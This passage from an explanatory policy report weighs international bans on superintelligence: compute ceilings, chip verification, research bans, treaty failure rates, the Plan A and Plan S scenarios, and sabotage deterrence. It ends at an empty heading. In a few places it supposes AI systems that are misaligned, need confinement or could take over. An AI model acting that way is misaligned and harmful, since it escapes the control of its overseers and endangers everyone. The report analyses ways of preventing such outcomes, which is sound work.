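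Regulators could also rely on features built into the chips themselves. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence, and chips whose location can be verified. To check a chip's location, a trusted station sends it a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the station.

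Most of this technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet meet the standard governments would need, including meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, which use security features inside chips, devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. It concludes that states could rely on these layers after significant further research. The MIRI authors expect secure on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop, because the chips' owner may be a government skilled enough to tamper with them.

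Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often replace missing verification technology. Inspectors and cameras already exist, and an operator can always cut the power. A ban could therefore begin before better tools were ready, but until then it would be more intrusive and leave more chips idle.

Hidden chips are a much harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to look for large sites only, and located the buildings housing just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. Intelligence agencies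 can surely do better, but they would be looking for something small. According to the table above, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in just over three weeks.

Such a run need not be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below the level at which they expected danger. If superintelligence took 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than six years to train it, and somebody would probably notice. If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, the same site would need just over two days. How well chip controls work therefore depends on how much compute superintelligence takes, which nobody knows.

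A ban on research is even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The MIRI draft lets anyone own twice that many without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret research group would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

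Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, AI that reviews companies' code, and auditors who work full-time inside the riskiest companies. Some have good precedents. For example, US regulators have kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Others, such as better lie detectors, are speculative. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would by itself cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave.

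That guess assumes that researchers are people. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But AIs that do research are easy to copy, and small ones can run on home computers. Governments could monitor these AIs more closely than they could decently monitor people, but only if they knew where the copies were. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before MIRI published the draft, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Verification is probably even weaker now that AI does more of the research.

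### Other versions of a ban

Earlier proposals are simpler, and some are much more permissive. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same 10²⁴ ceiling but no restrictions on research into algorithms. Instead, member states would review the ceiling every year and lower it as algorithms improved. They would also rehearse stopping a training run in an emergency. They would report their own hardware and negotiate an enforcement agency later, so the treaty would depend heavily on trust in its early years.

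Aguirre would set the ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than anyone had used when the proposal appeared. A second cap would limit the speed at which an AI system could run to 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. These caps are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and Aguirre does not expect them to prevent dangerous human-level AI. For that, the plan relies on licensing and legal liability. Developers of systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, and executives could be personally liable. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system lacked one of the three properties or was reliably controllable.

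| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Oversight begins at | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Research on better algorithms | Partly banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Restrictions could end when | Alignment methods have a record of success lasting years | An international agency has compelling evidence that it can build superintelligence safely | People understand AI well and have debated it globally |

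Aguirre's plan would be the easiest to start, since governments would have only a handful of companies to regulate in the chip supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows that its main gap is the lack of a method for finding hidden chips. Aguirre warns that a compute cap might not stay useful for long if algorithms keep improving.

In 2024 ControlAI, a British campaign group, published a stricter plan, *A Narrow Path*. Its first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre describes it as more centralized than *Keep the Future Human*, with all frontier AI development passing through one international body and outright prohibitions instead of graded rules. A single project would be easier to watch than dozens of competing ones, but countries would have to trust that body with a very dangerous technology. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it would take even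 more political will.

All four plans leave open the possibility of building superintelligence later, so all of them are delays.

### How far politics has come by December 2026

No government has banned superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. A government that carried it out would prevent superintelligence until those conditions were met, but the statement has no legal force and no plan for enforcement.

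The closest thing to such a law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), in the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. Even if it did, the law would stop only American developers, and MIRI estimates that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would target the fastest route to superintelligence but leave slower ones open.

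Three other proposals in Congress would regulate frontier AI without banning superintelligence. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for official evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which could come too late if the model is already dangerous inside the laboratory. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A determined regulator could use such powers to hold back superintelligence in the US, but none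 of the three proposals requires it to.

People inside the industry have mostly asked for a slower pace. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would slow the feedback loop between AI and AI research but not stop it, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

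Progress between the US and China matters most, because every serious plan depends on it. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China referred to keeping AI "always under human control".

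Scher and colleagues sketch six stages from a first declaration to the construction of superintelligence. The talks so far resemble parts of the first two, in which the countries make joint commitments and set up secure channels between officials. The two governments have not announced any limit on training, which belongs to the third stage, and they may not want one. Later in November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

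MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, responds to the charge that governments lack the will to act. It says many policies have no political support until something suddenly changes, such as a near miss, a surge of public concern or a better understanding among leaders. That is true, and attitudes did shift during 2026. But governments cannot count on a crisis coming early enough to help, and the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers as soon as 2027.

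### Objections and replies

Many people object that a ban would give up too many of AI's benefits. Aguirre replies that AI tools could provide most of them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the training compute of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. That puts it at around 10²⁰ FLOP, well below the level at which even MIRI's monitoring begins, so a ban would still allow tools of that size. Aguirre also argues that little would be lost by waiting, because if superintelligence does offer something more, almost everyone can still enjoy it later.

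The second reply is weaker than the first. A large share of people alive today would die during a delay of several decades and miss whatever came afterwards. Aguirre concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer and considers this a real drawback.

Others would agree to a pause, but not yet, and this is often the best timing in Bostrom's models. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can tell when a model is about to become dangerous, so waiting until the last moment may mean stopping too late. Waiting would also let chips spread and give governments time to build secret data centres. They doubt that early human-level AIs could solve alignment during a brief pause, since those AIs might fail or be misaligned themselves. Much of this argument still holds, but it is partly too late for the 2025 plan to stop before AI could automate research.

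Scher and colleagues propose banning research, but they call such restrictions normally a bad idea and say they would avoid them if limits on chips were enough. They cite two precedents. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and in 1975 biologists agreed among themselves not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA. But no court has settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional, and the biologists were restraining a small field with little money at stake. A ban could also hinder alignment research, because methods that make a general model safer often make it more useful too, and officials would have to decide which of them to allow.

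The most serious objection to a ban is that it helps cheats. If honest developers stop, a secret project faces less competition and may get to superintelligence first. Scher replies that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would give its owner no advantage, because it would kill its owner along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat. But a government that thought its own scientists had solved alignment would have a very strong reason to cheat, and those scientists might be wrong.

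So the treaty has to catch cheats early enough to stop them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries and finds that they can sustain it as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. This gets harder over time because, as computing power increases, a secret project can reach the level at which AI was paused sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In the model, cheaper monitoring extends the pause only by months. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

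## How long could a ban hold?

Even a ban that started well could fail within a few decades. Governments could abandon the agreement or stop enforcing it. Someone could secretly build the AI it forbids. Or dangerous AI could become so cheap to build that inspectors could no longer watch everyone able to build it. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) expects all three dangers to grow with time and concludes that a deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

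Alexander, a blogger, was explaining the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the US and China hold superintelligence back until about 2040. *AI 2040* estimates how long such a deal would last and how much a cheater could hide. Many of the numbers below come from it, and the AI Futures Project says it is very unsure of them.

### How fast dangerous AI gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same ability with less training compute. The familiar estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. It studied models from 2012 to 2023 and concentrated on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put the results of many tests on a single scale to compare models that had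 never been run on the same test. This gave a faster rate, about sixfold a year.

Suppose a training run takes C operations today, the legal limit is L, and the compute needed falls by a factor r each year. The run fits under the limit after t years, where:

t = log(C / L) / log(r)

If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, it needs a hundred times MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a legal training run could produce an equivalent model after log(100) / log(3), or about 4.2 years. At a factor of six each year, that would take about 2.6 years.

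A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a realistic starting point. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He also thinks better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do.

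MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16× to 60× per year. The analysis covers 2023 to 2025, includes the training that follows pretraining, and tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader objected that most of the effect comes from a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods, so later models could easily match them with much less.

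That is a good objection to using the higher range to measure how fast the best methods improve. But a treaty inspector also needs to know how soon somebody could cheaply repeat what a leading laboratory has already done, and catching up can be faster than improving the best methods. The table shows how long a 10²⁶ FLOP model would stay out of reach at each rate.

| Fall in compute needed | Until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough (MIRI's ceiling) | Until 10²² FLOP is enough (where MIRI's monitoring begins) |
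|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times a year | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 times a year | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times a year | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The last column matters most, because the 16 chips that anyone may own without monitoring can do 10²² operations in about two weeks. Once that is enough to build something dangerous, someone could build it on hardware that inspectors don't monitor. Alexander likewise argues that if any university could afford the necessary hardware, two rivals who distrust each other could no longer make a deal, because either could be hiding a few scattered machines.

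Regulators could keep lowering the ceiling as methods improved. But a ceiling that fell threefold a year would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²⁰ FLOP in a little over eight years, and AlphaFold took roughly 10²⁰. Regulators would have to exempt a growing number of useful tools and check that nobody was abusing the exemptions.

The trend must stop somewhere, since no method can train a capable model with no compute. The human brain gives a very rough idea of where. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post on the scenario's open questions, put the brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second, while Bostrom used 10¹⁷. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person reaches adult ability after roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. This leaves out what evolution built into the brain, and a superintelligence would have to do far more than a person. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think progress will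 stop safely above MIRI's ceiling.

### Would the limits slow the research itself?

The rates above come from years when laboratories could use as many chips as they could buy. A ban would take away most of those chips, which might slow progress.

The best evidence for this is that some improvements only help in large training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which relies heavily on a 2025 study by Gundlach and others, describes how the transformer replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader estimated that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a ban stopped only that share, progress would run at a tenth of its usual speed. A hundredfold fall in the compute needed would then take 42 years instead of 4.2, or 26 years at the faster rate.

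Other evidence suggests that progress would be harder to stop. A reply to that account, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many improvements that Gundlach's team did not test. One of them, a training method called Muon, by itself roughly halves the compute needed. The reply also compares Gopher, a 2021 model, with two model families from 2023. Gopher matched their score on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and its makers had described hardly any new algorithms that could explain this.

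Better data may be part of the explanation. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* quotes a study that compared each year's public training recipes with that year's public datasets, from 2019 to 2025. At the fairly small scale of the study, datasets accounted for most of the gain. This is a problem for a research ban, because people collect and clean text for many innocent reasons and anyone can copy the resulting datasets. A law against better algorithms would miss much of the progress unless it also covered better data.

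AIs that do AI research also make it harder to estimate how long a ban could hold. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, algorithmic progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments, so making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. On this view, a shortage of chips would hold back even a very large workforce of AIs. But METR found a much larger speed-up at Anthropic, 1.9 times, and attributed most of it to AI.

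OpenAI's records also show a sudden acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, compares how well 13 OpenAI models predicted some of the company's code that they had not seen in training. The models' log-perplexity (lower means better predictions) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

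These scores do not directly measure the rate of algorithmic progress, because OpenAI was also using more compute. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user similarly suggests that two years of ordinary research reached OpenAI's models at once, just as the company started scaling up again. A compute cap would have prevented some of this acceleration.

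Anthropic's speed-up may also have a less worrying explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models may have sped up for the same reason a year later. If so, they might keep improving at the faster rate without speeding up further.

Nobody has tested any of this under a real ban. One critic of *AI 2040* doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, because they would be arguing over small changes in many countries while companies copied one another. At half speed, the hundredfold fall would take five to eight years. Another participant in the discussion thinks heavy restrictions on chip supply could alone cause a delay of 15 to 30 years, even if research continued. Both numbers are guesses, but the restrictions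 on chips are probably the more dependable part of a ban, because inspectors can find chips more easily than ideas.

Governments could instead limit how capable a model is, whatever compute went into it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that laboratories agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity. Kaplan objects that the training after pretraining can make a model far more capable without changing this score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, log-perplexity than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so a limit would have stopped it first, even though o3 scored higher on an index of abilities (149 against 137). Kaplan would rather combine several kinds of test with auditors inside the companies. Limits on capability would not go out of date as algorithms improved, but they would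 restrain only developers whose models somebody can examine.

### How much could a covert project hide?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US and China could trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips. In Alexander's worst case, China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous AI it can. The forecasters calculate that China would still need more than a decade to set off runaway improvement in AI.

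A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying estimate that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US clear evidence of cheating, if it started diverting chips a year before the deal and both countries did their jobs well. The forecasters give this range an 80% chance of containing the true figure. The scenario assumes a covert project with the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, out of about 200 million worldwide.

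That small share is still a lot of chips. Running at half their full speed, 500,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in less than five days. If a covert project could connect its chips well enough, it could therefore train something like the leading models of 2026 many times over.

In the forecasters' model, research holds the project back because it has to find better methods with less than 1% of the world's compute, while the open projects have nearly all the rest. The decade therefore depends on the same unsettled question of whether research needs a lot of compute. The time would be shorter if good ideas came mostly from small experiments, or if the project could copy ideas from everyone else. The forecasters say their own team had different intuitions about this.

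The project would also have to stay hidden. Satellites reliably detect sites with more than about 10,000 H100s, so the project would need about 50 sites just below that size, each with its own staff and power supply. One critic of the scenario adds that most chips wear out after about five years. The same critic thinks spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding the project. Even a 10% chance of discovery each year would leave a 35% chance of staying secret for a decade.

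Smuggling cases suggest that small diversions are easy to miss. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy around 430 H100s at 2025 prices, but smugglers probably brought in at least 100,000. Investigators with only public records can document very little of the trade, though a treaty would give inspectors much better records.

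### The annual failure rate

A deal can also fail even if no one hides chips. In July 2026, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, estimated a roughly 35–40% chance that an international slowdown deal would dissolve or become much less effective within five years. Lifland thought the two kinds of failure were about equally likely and stressed that the estimate was very uncertain.

The annual failure rate is the chance that a regime still standing at the start of a year collapses or stops working during it. If the rate is f and stays the same, the chance of lasting n years is:

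S = (1 − f)ⁿ

If a deal has a 35% risk of failing within five years, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is about 8.3%, since (1 − 0.083)⁵ ≈ 0.65. A 40% risk over five years gives 9.7% a year. At these rates, only about 5–8% of such deals would last 30 years (0.60⁶ to 0.65⁶).

| Annual failure rate | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
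| 4% (roughly Lifland's risk of dissolution alone) | 82% | 66% | 29% |
| 8.3% (Lifland's lower figure) | 65% | 42% | 8% |
| 9.7% (Lifland's higher figure) | 60% | 36% | 5% |

For a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, the rate would have to be about 0.35%, less than a twentieth of Lifland's.

The rate would probably not stay constant. It might fall as inspectors gained experience, verification technology improved, and people who had wanted to build superintelligence found other work. It would also seem to fall if some deals were sturdier than others, because the weak ones would break first. Suppose half of possible deals fail at 20% a year and half at 1%. About 36% would fail within five years, which fits Lifland's estimate, but 37% would last 30 years. The same five-year risk is therefore compatible with very different long-run risks, and nobody knows when signing a deal whether it is a sturdy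 one.

The rate could also rise. Each year of algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed to cheat and leaves less time to respond. Leaders who did not negotiate the deal come to power, and if the ban works, no disaster happens to remind them why it exists.

Countries that fear AI would still have some temptation to cheat. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant argued that two fearful countries would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. The history of arms control has examples of both cheating and keeping to agreements.

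### What happened to earlier treaties and bans

New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons from 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries with no treaty limiting their arsenals (Arms Control Association, *Virtual Briefing*, 2026). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 lasted 30 years before the US left it. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* describes that decision as the start of a long decline in arms control between the two countries. The US left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, two years after it took effect.

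The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done much better. It has been in force since 1970, nearly every country belongs to it, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that cooperation between the superpowers sustained the system and that their rivalry is now weakening it. A ban on superintelligence would depend on cooperation between the US and China in much the same way.

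The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted to it in 1992. A large state can evidently keep a forbidden programme going for well over a decade, at least if nobody has a right to inspect it.

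Arms control treaties often have weak oversight. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, studied 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. On paper, MIRI's draft and *AI 2040* would both provide much stronger oversight.

These five treaties allow a crude check on Lifland's estimate. The table counts failures in two ways. Under the lenient count, a treaty fails when it no longer exists or no longer works for most members. Under the strict count, it fails when the first member breaks it badly, which is closer to what matters if one superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe.

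| Treaty | Years before failure, lenient | Years before failure, strict |
|---|---|---|
| New START | 12 | 12 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 30 | 30 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2 | 2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 56, still in force | 33 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 51, still in force | 0 |
| Failures per year | 3 in 151, or 2.0% | 5 in 77, or 6.5% |

At a failure rate of 2.0% a year, a treaty has about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years, compared with about 13% at 6.5% a year. These rates come from only five famous treaties, and a different selection would give different rates. But Lifland's 8–10% does not look wildly pessimistic next to the strict count, especially since the technology a superintelligence ban restrains would keep getting cheaper.

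Supporters of a halt prefer the example of human cloning. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and many countries then banned cloning people. No global treaty forbids it and the US has no federal law against it, yet nobody is known to have produced a cloned child. Technical difficulty does not seem to be the only obstacle, because Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

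That is nearly 30 years of restraint with very little enforcement. It probably worked because few people want a cloned child badly enough to accept the dangers and the disgrace. Advanced AI could bring enormous wealth and military power, so a taboo against building it would have to be much stronger. Even a strong taboo may not stop one determined person. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, which he had created against the rules. Almost everyone condemned him, and he went to prison.

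Some sceptics doubt that arms control is a useful model for AI. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that governments are wrong to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because it is a general-purpose technology. It also argues that China is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. Chips can at least be counted, which answers part of the first objection. In reply to the second, *AI 2040* argues that a country that is losing a race has a good reason to accept an enforced tie.

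### Plan A and Plan S

*AI 2040* recommends a course called Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* takes the view that people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Alexander says the monitoring equipment could be ready in one or two years. AI development pauses briefly, then resumes under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as top human experts and use enormous numbers of them to work on alignment. The plan relies on keeping these AIs confined, since nobody can yet be sure they are trustworthy. If this work succeeds, superintelligence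 follows in about 2040; otherwise, the pause can continue.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed Plan A in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan's authors give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, but he considers every alternative worse.

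Plan S is a halt to AI progress. In the version Lifland likes best, AI stops improving for at least three to five years and then advances much more slowly than under Plan A. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for a similar halt.

Lifland prefers Plan A to a halt mainly because deals tend to fail. If Plan A's deal collapses after three years, people will at least have had better AIs working on alignment research and helping with political decisions during that time. A halt of the same length would gain time but produce much less knowledge. Lifland also guesses that a halt would be more likely to collapse, because the better AIs under Plan A could help invent technology that makes the deal more stable.

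The same estimate is a problem for Plan A, which needs the deal to last about ten years. If the failure rate stayed at 8–10% a year, the deal would have only a 36–42% chance of lasting that long. Plan A therefore depends on its improved AIs lowering the rate, and on enough having been learned by the time the deal fails.

People who prefer Plan S think it is much easier to carry out. Officials would only have to enforce a rule against training new AI until there is a very strong consensus in favour of it. Under Plan A, they would have to keep deciding how much more capability is safe while companies pressed them to allow more, and one mistake could be fatal. Some critics also doubt that the AIs Plan A allows would be much use for the hardest alignment research, so the extra risk might bring very little benefit. Lifland accepts that Plan A carries more risk of someone scaling up too fast by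 mistake.

Plan A would make laboratories publish nearly all their research, so that outsiders could spot dangerous work and companies would have less to gain from making discoveries. One critic instead wants security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading new methods, because most progress in AI has come from people freely sharing ideas. A reader replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew a very efficient method, either could run a superintelligence without the other noticing. Publishing the method would be worse, because then anyone could run one. Openness therefore makes sense only if regulators can stop the most dangerous research before there is anything to publish.

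One participant suggested a harsher form of Plan S that deals with Lifland's main objection. The US, China and their allies would destroy a large share of their AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. If the deal failed, everyone would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild. At Lifland's failure rates, a deal lasts about 10 to 12 years on average, so the total delay would average 20 to 32 years. Governments could also negotiate a new deal while they rebuilt. The participant hoped the great powers might become as friendly over a century as France and Germany have since 1926. Others would use the time to make people more intelligent.

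A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would matter little in a world with hundreds of millions of them, but if nearly everyone else had destroyed theirs, nobody could overtake the owner, who might reach superintelligence after a decade or two of patient work. The participant who made the suggestion answered that a secret AI would also have far less to take over in a world without large data centres and robot factories.

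Destroying the factories seems the better way to make a long ban last, because a technical barrier would remain for a while if the political agreement failed. But governments would be much harder to persuade to do this. Lifland thinks even a very stable halt should end in superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain a danger throughout.

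Plan A has the opposite problem, because the world keeps building chips during the deal. Tom Davidson, another critic, calls the extra compute "dry tinder". Kokotajlo says a race that restarted after some years could begin with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. The plan's remedy is to destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's data centres. Alternatively, the US could build in Mongolia and China could build in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. This works only if a government is willing to destroy its rival's most valuable property during a crisis, and if the rival doesn't start a war in response.

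## Could powerful states block dangerous AI by force or threat?

In Plan A, governments destroy each other's data centres only after a deal has failed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts with the threat of sabotage instead. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They predict that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds.

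They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM can begin before states sign any agreement, which makes it an attractive answer to Hobson, who ruled out plans that need everyone to cooperate.

### Sabotage as a game

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument for deterrence into three steps, assuming the US leads in AI. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence, whether the US controls it or not. Second, China attacks American AI projects, or threatens to. Third, the US backs down rather than risk a world war. The US and China could swap roles, and Russia might have even more reason to use sabotage, since it can't otherwise compete in AI.

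A small game shows what the last two steps require. Suppose the rival would lose L if the leader's project succeeded, and believes the project has a probability p of succeeding if nobody interferes. Sabotage costs the rival C, which includes the risk of war, and stops the project with probability s. Doing nothing costs the rival p × L on average, while sabotage costs C + (1 − s) × p × L. The rival should therefore choose sabotage when:

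C < s × p × L

The leader gains G if it succeeds. If sabotage stops it, it ends up worse off by K than if it had never raced. It should hold back when:

(1 − s) × p × G < s × K

The table sets L and G at 100 and shows how much depends on the other numbers.

| Assumptions | Rival chooses sabotage if it costs less than | Leader holds back if its loss is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Project has a 50% chance, sabotage works 80% of the time | 40 | 12.5 |
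| Same, but sabotage works 20% of the time | 10 | 200 |
| Same as the first row, but the rival thinks the project has only a 5% chance | 4 | 12.5 |

For deterrence to work, both conditions have to hold, and the leader has to believe that the rival will act.

Fear of a misaligned superintelligence may not be enough to stop a race without some such threat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than:

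V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is a fixed loss. If π is 10% and I is negligible, the prize has to be worth at least nine times the damage to justify a strike. A state can avoid that damage by waiting. In the AI race model, waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, so D drops out of the decision and deters no one, however large it is. MAIM adds a harm that a state can avoid by holding back.

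*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) is more hopeful. It models two states that each choose to race or pause, and works out how much a state must stand to lose before pausing is in its own interest. The leading state may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a state that has fallen behind is tempted to cut corners. The paper draws on earlier work that treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state does best if both hold back. If that is right, evidence that the other side has stopped might matter more than threats.

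### What the critics dispute

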